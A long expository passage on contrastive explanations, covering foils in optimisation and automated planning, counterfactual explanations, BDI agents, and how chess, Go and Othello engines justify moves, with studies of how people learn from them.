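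An extra limit can only remove plans, so with an exact solver the new best value is never higher than the old one. The difference is the price of the foil. If the owner keeps asking, she can see how the price grows:

| Benches required | Best plan | Profit | Price of the foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 tables | 20 | 0 |
| at least 1 | 3 tables, 1 bench | 19 | 1 |
| at least 2 | 2 tables, 2 benches | 18 | 2 |
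| at least 3 | 3 benches | 12 | 8 |

The first two benches cost her a hundred dollars each. The third costs six hundred, because three benches use up all the varnish and leave none for tables. Each row also covers more plans than the one it shows. If the solver proves that 19 is the best value with y ≥ 1, then no plan that contains a bench can do better than 19.

The same approach works for automated planners. A planner receives a *model*, which describes the possible actions, what each requires and changes, the starting situation, the goal and a measure such as total duration. It returns a timed list of actions. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that users might ask. They may ask why the planner chose an action, why it didn't choose another, why its proposal is cheaper or safer than theirs, or why something can't be done. Once the plan is running,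 they may ask why it needs replacing, or why it doesn't. Fox and colleagues warn against answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which tell the user nothing new.

One of their examples has two planetary rovers that must collect samples, take a picture and send back the data in as little time as possible. In the planner's solution, which takes 53.003 time units, Rover0 collects a rock sample. A user asks why Rover1 doesn't collect it instead. Fox and colleagues remove the action from Rover0's options and run the planner again. In the new plan Rover1 does everything, which takes 63.006 units.

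That answers the question but doesn't explain why Rover1 does everything. When they require Rover0 to do something, the planner adds a pointless drive for Rover0 to the same 63-unit plan. When they require Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner finds no plan. Re-solving showed that the alternatives were worse or impossible, but not why. The useful explanation came from reading the model. Rover0 can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries the camera needed for the picture, so the rock sample is the only job Rover0 can do.

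### The method in full

Krarup and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure. The user picks a question from a set of templates, such as "why is action A not used, rather than being used?" Software translates the question into a constraint and adds it to the model. The user's planner solves the restricted problem, and a separate program checks that the resulting plan is valid in the original model. The user then sees the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either.

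The translation needs no change to the planner. To force an action into the plan, the software creates a new fact, "this action has happened", which only that action can make true, and adds the fact to the goal.

Their running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, must move two pallets. In the best plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Jerry makes both deliveries, even though Tom passes the second pallet early on. If Tom is forced to load that pallet, the plan takes 23.502 minutes. A user might also ask why Tom prepares a shelf so long before Jerry needs it. If Tom does it at least eight minutes later, he is in Jerry's way when Jerry arrives, and the plan takes 7.5 minutes longer. Here the comparison does show the reason, because the user can see the robots get in each other's way.

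A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user meant. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) required Tom to pick up the pallet at the moment he first stood beside it. In the resulting plan, he loads it, immediately puts it back and drives off. The plan takes 23.504 minutes, but the extra time doesn't show whether Tom should deliver the pallet. For another foil, in which Tom had to prepare a shelf that neither delivery needs, Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter rule, requiring the preparation to contribute to a goal. The planner satisfied even this rule by having Tom set a pallet down on that shelf and pick it up again on the way to its destination, in a plan that took 29.003 minutes.

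Some foils allow no plan. If the owner insists on 4 tables and a bench, a solver can only report that the problem is infeasible. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a more helpful reply, which names a set of requirements that can't all hold and suggests which one to relax. The owner would learn that her request conflicts with the 24-hour labour limit, and that raising the limit to 28 hours would resolve the conflict.

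### What users asked and how they rated the answers

To find out what people want to know about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, packages travelled by truck and plane, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". The researchers classed 151 of the 168 (89.9%) as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan.

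That figure depends partly on how the researchers classified the questions. The most common type, with 75 questions, was "why is action A used, rather than not being used?" Any plain "why A?" fits this type, because the researchers added "rather than not being used" themselves. Only 35 questions named a different action that the person had expected at that point. The study is therefore clear evidence that people ask about particular decisions, but weaker evidence that they usually have a definite alternative in mind.

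A second study had 20 volunteers question the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Half saw the original plan and the foil's plan with costs and differences highlighted, and the other half saw them without highlighting. The first group asked an average of 5.1 questions each, and the second asked 3.7. The first group's median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 on a five-point scale, and the second group's was 3.

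Both groups received a plan built around their foil, so comparing them tests the effect of the highlighting rather than of contrastive explanation itself. The study measured participants' satisfaction, not whether they could tell a good plan from a bad one. Some participants wanted more than a comparison, and one asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

### When the foil turns out better

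Most planners for problems with durations and quantities don't guarantee the best plan. Krarup and colleagues tested how their method works with such a planner by generating 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems. The planner failed to answer 86 within the time limit. For the rest, it usually needed a few seconds more or less than for the original problem.

On the harder problems, many of the restricted plans were better than the originals. In the largest improvement, replacing one action shortened a plan for moving and stacking crates from about 256 time units to about 171, although the planner had the same amount of time to find each plan. The extra constraint had steered the search away from a poor region, even though nobody had chosen the questions to target weak points.

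Krarup and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a user who doubts a plan may end up with a better one. If the restricted plan is better, the original wasn't optimal. But if it is worse, the foil may be a bad idea, or the planner may have missed a good plan that includes it. To rule out the second possibility, the user needs a bound on how good any plan with the foil can be. For the dispatcher, a proof that every tour with the bakery first is at least 188 km long would show that none of them beats her 187 km tour.

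Even then, she has learned about only one foil. "Bakery first" covers many tours, but she has to think of asking about it. If a better tour starts in a part of town she never considers, she won't discover it from answers about the bakery, however satisfying they are.

### When the user and the planner disagree about the problem

The user and the planner must use the same names for actions and objects, because a foil has to be expressible in the model. "Why did this delivery take so long?" can't be translated directly, so Krarup and colleagues suggest asking several narrower questions. A dispatcher can't ask for the best tour without fees if the model doesn't include fees. If the model also omits a low bridge, the tours for her foils may also go under it, and the validity check will accept them because it uses the same model. She can forbid the road once she notices, but that constraint applies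 only to the current problem.

The user may also be comparing plans on a measure that the planner never considered. Fox and colleagues point out that many planners can minimise duration but very few can minimise cost. They suggest scoring both plans on the user's measure and telling her if the planner used another. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) have a robot compare plans on cost, duration and number of tasks, then describe only the differences. Asked to bring a drink, it finds that fetching tea takes 6 tasks and 27 seconds, and fetching cola takes 8 tasks and 59 seconds. By default it calls a plan better only if the plan is better on all three measures. When the measures conflict, it gives no verdict and leaves the person to decide which matters more.

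A hidden objective causes more trouble. Cashmore and colleagues count it as a strength that explanations come from the user's own trusted planner, but the dispatcher's planner secretly ranks tours by fees. If she asks for the bakery first, it will return the bakery-first tour with the highest fees. That tour might be 198 km long when a 191 km one exists, making her idea look worse than it is. She can avoid this by giving the restricted problem to a different solver or by requiring a bound with a certificate.

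An accurate comparison of 187 km with 191 km would still leave out the fees. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process. Their method works with any planner because it doesn't use information about the planner's internal workings, but this also means it can't explain why the planner chose a particular plan.

### What would have to change for the foil to be best

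A person affected by a decision may have a different question. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a region that doesn't get a depot for disaster relief. Its officials may want to know what would have made their region the right choice, such as a population 5% larger, rather than how much worse the overall plan would be with a depot there. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the inputs that would make a solution of the desired kind optimal.

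Engelhardt and colleagues distinguish *weak* and *strong* counterfactual explanations. A change to the inputs is a weak explanation if at least one optimal solution of the changed problem has the desired property, and a strong one if all of them do. If the workshop's owner wants a plan with benches, raising what a bench earns from 4 to 5 is a weak explanation, because it produces the tie described earlier. If prices move in steps of one, the smallest strong explanation is 6, at which 2 tables and 2 benches earn 22 and every plan without benches earns less. If prices could take any value, there would be no smallest strong explanation, because any price above 5 would work but 5 itself would not.

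The smallest change isn't always useful advice. If only the labour limit may change, the nearest counterfactual that includes a bench is to take an hour away. With 23 hours the workshop can't make a fourth table, so the best plan is 3 tables and 1 bench. But the owner probably wanted to know that 28 hours would let her add a bench to the 4 tables.

Finding such explanations is also harder than re-solving with a foil. The claim is that some change exists after which no plan beats this one. Optimality is already hard to certify because it is a claim about all plans, and here one must also search for the change. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable change exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems with this "some, then all" structure, even if every quantity is 0 or 1 and only one constraint may change. Their exact methods handled small problems of up to 40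 items within a few hours. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) proposes a faster heuristic that allows changes to several constraints at once.

### Using the foil to shorten an explanation

The reasons for a choice are easier to find in some software agents. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions by working down a tree of goals and options, some of which have conditions attached. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it didn't borrow someone else's card, the explanation includes only two of the six, that it had its own card and that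 it prefers using its own.

The conditions come from the tree that the agent follows, so they describe what determined its options. The preferences are less informative because the basic version of the method infers them from the choice, counting any available option the agent didn't take as less preferred. Recording what the agent values about each option allows a more precise answer.

Winikoff tested the explanations using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and collected 104 usable responses. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those given full ones. The median trust scores, out of 5, were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced clearly more trust than no explanation. In two of six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people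 given none.

When asked directly, participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. Winikoff suspects that a badly chosen foil explains some of this. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. It didn't answer the question of participants who had wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so the higher trust doesn't show that contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad decision.

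### Whether people decide better afterwards

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured people's decision-making skills rather than their opinions of the explanations. Earlier experiments had found that AI recommendations with ordinary explanations often leave people's own skills unchanged, partly because people rely on the recommendation and barely read the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues thought the explanations were also at fault because they give reasons for the AI's choice without addressing what the person would have chosen.

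One exercise recommendation system uses one model to make the recommendation and another to predict what an average person would pick. The system finds how the two choices differ, and a language model writes up the differences as an explanation. The user doesn't have to supply a foil (the alternative to compare against), which helps because people have difficulty thinking of the right one. However, a prediction for the average person may not fit a particular user.

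The experiment divided 628 people into five groups. One had no AI help, one had ordinary explanations, and three had contrastive explanations. The foil in those three groups was either predicted, random, or the participant's own first answer. People who saw predicted foils improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. They also learned more than people who saw random foils, but that difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker than the evidence that contrast helps.

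The experiment measured only short-term learning. Participants learned how the options differ, which is a justification for a choice. Knowing this could improve their own choices even if the differences played no part in how the AI made its choice. Participants whose own first answers were used as foils were not significantly more accurate and did not learn significantly more than those given predicted foils, and they felt less competent and less autonomous.

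## What a chess engine's preferred move claims

Unlike a delivery planner, who decides every part of a plan, a chess player chooses only every other move. The opponent will look for the most damaging reply, so calling a move good is a claim about every possible reply. Chess engines, the programs that recommend moves, play far better than any person, but they rarely prove that claim.

### How an engine scores a move

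*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes the basic method chess engines use to choose a move, which has not changed since Claude Shannon proposed it in 1950. The engine searches through possible continuations, evaluates the positions it reaches, and picks the move whose continuation it rates best. In Stockfish 18, the strongest engine when the paper was written, a neural network evaluates millions of positions per second.

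Engines combine these evaluations by a rule called *minimax*. A position where the engine is to move gets the score of the engine's best move, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the score of the reply that is worst for the engine. The engine applies this rule backward from the end of the search until it has a score for each move it could play now.

The engine scores positions in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A formula used by the chess website Lichess converts an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns into a winning chance of roughly 57–61%. The engine also shows the *principal variation*, the line in which both sides play the moves that the search rated best.

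### Dropping a move after one reply

Suppose an engine looks one move and one reply ahead. It has two moves to choose from, and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores below are in pawns, from the engine's side:

| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | −2 | not examined | not examined | at most −2 |

The opponent's best reply to A gives A a score of 3. The first reply to B gives −2, so the engine can stop examining B. The other two replies might lower B's score further, but they can't raise it, because the opponent can choose the first. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, always gives the same best score as a full search to the same depth. Here it skips two of the six evaluations. If the engine had started with B, it would have needed all six.

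A single strong reply is enough to reject B, but recommending A requires an answer to every reply the opponent could make. In the delivery example, adding up the legs of the planner's tour gave its length, and only the comparison with other tours required a claim about all of them. In chess, even the value of the recommended move depends on a claim about all the opponent's replies.

### The smallest proof of a score

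A deeper search has to examine more than one line to dismiss a move. After the reply that refutes B, the engine's side moves again, and the search has to show that none of that side's options repairs the damage.

Let b be the number of legal moves in each position and d the number of half-moves searched, where a half-move is one move by one player. A full search evaluates b^d final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that any method must evaluate at least

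b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of them to establish the minimax score. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. Chess Programming Wiki credits Michael Levin with pointing out this count in 1961. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so for six half-moves the minimum is 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 positions, out of about 1.84 billion.

The formula has two powers because the proof has two parts. The first shows that the engine's side can get at least the stated score, which takes one good move at each of its turns and considering all 35 replies at each of the opponent's. The second shows that the opponent can keep it from getting more, which takes one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and considering all 35 moves at each of the engine's. Each part covers 42,875 positions. They share only the position at the end of the principal variation, so the formula subtracts 1.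 An optimisation solver closes its gap similarly, with a solution on one side and a bound on the other.

The best move accounts for 44,099 of the 85,749 positions, and each of the 34 other moves accounts for 1,225. Dismissing a bad move takes much less analysis than supporting the best one, but still far more than anyone would want to read.

An engine gets close to the minimum only if it tries the best moves first. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. The first move the programs tried was good enough at least 90% of the time in deeply searched positions where one good move could end the search. The proof can also be smaller than the formula predicts, because different move orders often lead to the same position and the engine can reuse its earlier result. For a nine-half-move chess search,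 this reuse cuts the minimum to about a quarter.

Most engines, though, stop at the first refutation that works, whether or not it is the easiest to follow. Plaat and colleagues describe a case where one move wins the queen through a series of checks and another leads, through quiet moves, to a small positional advantage. Either may be enough to end the search. A person would much rather see the checks, but an engine that tries the quiet move first won't search for them.

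### One line out of thousands

Users usually see a score and the principal variation, which is one of the many lines a proof would need. If the opponent plays something else, the user has to find a reply alone or ask the engine again.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) measured how much this matters. A language model turned an engine's analysis of chess puzzles into written advice, and players then tried to solve the puzzles with it. The researchers scored each final position by the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. With the advice, o3, an OpenAI language model from 2025, reached the best possible average, 0.722, when the opponent always played the engine's top reply. Its average fell to 0.619 when the researchers tried three replies at each turn and continued with the one that o3 handled worst. The advice raised the average of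 thirty students by 0.152 against the top reply, but by only half as much in the harder test.

Most engines also have a mode that lists several candidate moves, each with a score and line. This takes more computation, because ordinary pruning gives the engine only a limit on how good B could be. Users whose foil isn't on the list can play it on the board and see how the engine replies, much as the workshop's owner added her bench to the problem as a constraint.

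A chess engine gives its users only moves and scores. Press and Golubev point out that the score identifies the preferred move but not the chess ideas behind it. When they asked language models to find features that distinguish the positions after a good move from those after a weaker one, the models often picked accidental features, such as a black pawn on a particular square, that were also present in similar positions where the advantage was gone. Press and Golubev's own method finds features that track the advantage more reliably. They say their test doesn't measure whether those features match the engine's internal reasoning, so the features can justify the move but may not explain why the engine chose it.

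### Proof of a score and proof of a result

Even if an engine examines every position needed to prove its score, its proof that A is worth 3 still depends on the network's numbers at the end of the search being correct. A number like "+3" is an estimate of how promising a position looks, but under the rules of chess, every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. The proof is therefore about a stand-in for the real objective, which is to win.

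Engines such as Stockfish usually don't prove even that much, because they also use rules of thumb to skip some moves that look poor or search them less deeply. These rules are usually right. A forced checkmate is an exception, because once the engine has found a mate against every defence, its lines end in actual results instead of estimates.

Searching further corrects many bad estimates. In an interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler said that much of the initial evaluation in older versions of Stockfish was wrong, but that the search "squashes" the errors. He considers the search far too deep to explain to people and thinks the evaluation is more promising to explain. Researchers have since tried to teach grandmasters ideas taken from the neural network of AlphaZero, another chess program.

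### Endgame tables and solved games

Once only a few pieces are left, chess programs can use proof instead of estimates. An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result of each under perfect play. To build one, a program first marks all the checkmates. It then marks the positions where the attacker can mate in one move, then those where every defensive move leads to a position already marked, and so on. If the program never marks a position, the attacker can't force a win from it. Anyone can check an entry against the entries for positions one move away.

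Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories did this for queen against rook in the early 1980s, covering 1.9 million positions, according to ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play*. A complete set of tables for seven pieces now takes up 18.4 terabytes. The set for eight pieces was still incomplete in 2022 but was expected to exceed 700 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*.

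The same article includes a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves. The only winning move is a rook move. A strong engine with six-piece tables finds it after a minute on a laptop, but rates Black as only slightly better. A player who trusted that score might conclude that the position couldn't be won.

Solving a whole game means proving its result from the opening position. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three levels:

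- A game is *ultra-weakly* solved if the result is known but no strategy for reaching it is. The mathematician John Nash, for example, proved that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but his proof doesn't say how.
- A game is *weakly* solved if there is also a practical strategy that secures the result from the opening position.
- A game is *strongly* solved if the result of every position that can arise is known.

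Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa did the same for Othello, which is also a draw. He had a strong program estimate the value of nearly three million early positions, then picked 2,587 that would settle the opening position if their estimates were right. To prove their values, he had to solve about 1.5 billion later positions, which meant searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all. Much of this work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, which he couldn't skip because even a very lopsided estimate isn't a proof.

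Nobody has solved chess. Takizawa suspects it could be the next game to be solved, but thinks this may require theoretical breakthroughs. Without proof, the conclusions of deep analysis can change, as they have for Go on a 9×9 board. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) kept most of the lines that had been rated as draws, but some evaluations had shifted a lot since 2024.

### Perfect moves that experts can't follow

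With a tablebase, users can choose any other legal move as a foil and learn for certain whether it wins, draws or loses. They may still have no idea why the best move is best.

A ChessBase article describes a position that White wins in 273 moves. White's king travels behind the pawns to the other end of the board, turns back the way it came after 129 moves, and eventually helps trap a bishop. Albert Silver, who wrote the article and whose rating peaked at about master level, could only joke that the plan was obvious. Experts have also been wrong about which endings are winnable. They long thought two bishops generally couldn't beat a lone knight, until Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win from more than 90% of positions.

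Which move is best also depends on what the table counts. In 1991 Lewis Stiller published a long win with rook and knight against two knights. His table minimised the number of moves to a capture that leaves a simpler winning position. White makes that capture at move 243 and mates at move 246, but a different 243rd move would have led to mate one move sooner. These tables also ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of the wins couldn't be forced in a tournament.

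When several moves lead to the same result, the proof doesn't show which is the most useful. Takizawa's Othello program never loses from the opening position, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search that mostly examines promising lines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary was so weak in general that amateurs could beat it.

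The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo misses many chances to save its stones. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still predicts that it will win even when its loss has been unavoidable for many moves. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

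KataGo's high scores reflected its success against opponents that played much as it did. They didn't show that it had an answer to every reply.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Another adversary beat a stronger version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even with 65,536 positions per move.

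Tseng and colleagues also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. The network learned to beat all the earlier adversaries from those rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of games against the network when it searched 512 positions per move. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only copies of itself does little to push a program to explore such positions. People, by contrast, can easily tell a beginner how to avoid the trap.

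### Disagreeing without being able to argue

Chess players can rarely explain an engine's mistake so clearly. Five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand told Theo Wait of Lichess at the 2026 Candidates Tournament that people can still disagree with engines, but "we have lost the ability to explain why" (quoted by Cui and colleagues). He also said that someone who follows an engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening already has the best idea, though not the finer points, and he thinks a player can now learn a new opening in two hours.

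To dispute an engine's move, a player has to propose a line. The engine finds a refutation, and the player must improve the line or give up. The player will almost always run out of improvements, which is good evidence for the engine's choice but not proof. In the 1998 position, a player who insisted that Black was winning would have been right, but couldn't have shown it without the tablebase.

The engine's score also doesn't account for every good reason a player may have to reject its move. Sadler points out that the players in a world championship match are people with limited memory and ability to calculate. Their assistants therefore have to turn engine analysis into something that will work against a human opponent. A move that scores 20 centipawns lower may be the better choice if the opponent is unlikely to find the only good reply.

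## Whether people can learn an engine's reasons

A chess player can copy an engine's move without being able to use the idea behind it in other positions. The same position almost never comes up again, and a line that refutes one plan is little help with the next. To play better, the player needs reasons that apply more widely. Researchers have tried to extract such reasons from engines as sets of example puzzles, true-or-false statements about the board, and written plans.

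### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network turns a position into thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, and then into suggested moves and a score between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in the activations. From these numbers, simple linear models could detect, for example, whether a player was ahead in material or had both bishops.

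A detector like this can find only concepts that somebody has already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that are present in AlphaZero but people lack. They represented each concept as a *concept vector*, a list with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a number that should be high when the concept is present.

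AlphaZero's search supplies the examples. For a given position, it produces a chosen line of play and other lines that it rated lower. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected line, and v for the weights. The method solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. If the chosen line is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A list of zeros would satisfy these constraints, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some positive margin.

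Suppose a network had only three activations and the margin were 2:

| After | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one move | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| two moves | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |

The weights must satisfy 2v₁ − v₃ ≥ 2 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 2. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (1, 0, 0), so the "concept" is just the first activation. The sum cannot be less than 1, because 2v₁ − v₃ is at most twice the sum and must be at least 2.

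A real layer has thousands of activations, and one pair of lines gives only a few constraints, so a huge number of weightings would separate the two lines. Most would be meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore add constraints from rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, and filter the results.

The first filter is for *teachability*. The researchers showed positions that exemplify the vector to another AI system that didn't yet know the concept, and kept the vector only if that system got better at new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter is for *novelty*. A vector passes if patterns from AlphaZero's own games can reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games can. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates. Passing the second filter shows that an idea is unusual in recorded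 human games, although some grandmasters may know it and rarely get to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The people in the study saw only chess puzzles, without the vectors or any description of them. In one puzzle, White has a queen and rooks near a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to the back row so it can move its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

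Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The last column below assumes that the phases were equally long, which fits the percentages exactly:

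| Grandmaster | Before | After | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 5 out of 12 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 3 out of 12 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 2 out of 12 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 1 out of 16 |

On these counts, the four players together improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. If the puzzles in both phases were equally hard and every answer was independent, luck would produce such a large difference only a few times in a hundred. But the later puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

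The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small numbers. By the third phase, the grandmasters had practised the format and seen that the natural attacking move in these puzzles is often wrong. A player who learned only to distrust the first move that came to mind could have scored higher without learning any of the concepts. To rule this out, other grandmasters would have had to study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about unrelated concepts and then take the same final test.

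*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a study of much weaker players, includes a control of roughly this kind. The researchers taught two basic tactics to online workers in three groups. One group saw recommended moves without explanations. Another saw useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The third saw empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the workers already knew. The researchers argue that almost any explanation will leave users more satisfied than none, so comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test.

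The journal version of the grandmaster study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), rightly says only that the results "suggest" an improvement. They are good evidence that some of the world's best players can get closer to AlphaZero's choices after studying a few dozen examples, but it is much less clear whether the concepts were responsible.

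### Motifs that hold after one move and not the other

The grandmasters had to work out the ideas themselves. Press and Golubev instead state each idea in a form that a computer can check. Their method, BinProp, compares the engine's best move with a weaker alternative. It looks for *motifs*, which are statements true in the positions that follow the best move and false in those that follow the alternative. The alternative is a foil, so the result is a contrastive explanation.

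A language model first builds up a stock of motifs, each written as a short program. BinProp runs every program on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two rates differ by more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a particular move, it selects motifs that fit sample positions after each of the two moves and are good general signs of a winning position.

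For a position from a 2022 game between Magnus Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, one explanation is that White's bishop and queen attack three squares near the black king, one of them undefended, while Black has no such attacks on White's king. A player could look for the same pattern in another game.

Press and Golubev test each motif on 24 positions that the language model hasn't seen. Eight follow the best move and keep the advantage, and eight follow the alternative. The other eight are *nearby negatives*, which begin with the best move but include a later error that loses the advantage. They look much like the first group, so a motif based on an accidental feature will usually be true of them too. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

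When Press and Golubev asked language models for motifs directly, most of the answers failed this test because they relied on accidental features, like the black pawn mentioned earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% with BinProp, the best result of the eight models tested.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that answered "true" or "false" at random would average about 35%, the same as the average for the worst of three sets of eight coin flips. So 29.6% can't mean that BinProp finds about 30% of the reason for a move. The average probably combines some strong motifs with many that fail badly on one group. A separate test gives better evidence that the score measures something useful. Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two continuations was better, and the sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish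 more often (a correlation of 0.66).

They also asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. This gave 232 judgements:

| Questions included | Judgements | Preferred BinProp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 48.5–70.9% |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% | 49.6–82.8% |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% | 48.4–94.7% |

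Every interval includes 50%, so the players may have had no preference for BinProp. There is slightly stronger evidence that they preferred whichever explanation had the higher score. On questions where at least three quarters agreed, the figure was 68.4% (51.4–84.0%). Two players who judged the same pair chose the same explanation only 63% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what explains a position well. The players also only had to rate the explanations, not use them.

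Some of the motifs would be hard for people to use. Of the 20 that Fable 5 found, 19 combine several ideas. One is true if the player can make a profitable capture, is besieging a weak pawn, has a safe advanced pawn, has trapped an enemy piece, or is attacking the king, provided that several other conditions also hold. It can therefore be true of two positions for unrelated reasons. A computer can easily check such a rule, but nobody could apply it quickly at the board.

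### Plans in words

Cui and colleagues judge an explanation by how well someone plays with its help. Their language model turned engine analysis into advice for chess puzzles. The analysis is a small *move tree*, which contains the engine's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's.

Two language models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, played 100 puzzles with different kinds of help. Their scores are again estimated winning chances, here against the most damaging of three replies. In this table, o3 wrote all the plans:

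| Help | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Written plan | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Written plan, revised after criticism | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Move tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Engine plays every move | 0.877 | 0.877 |

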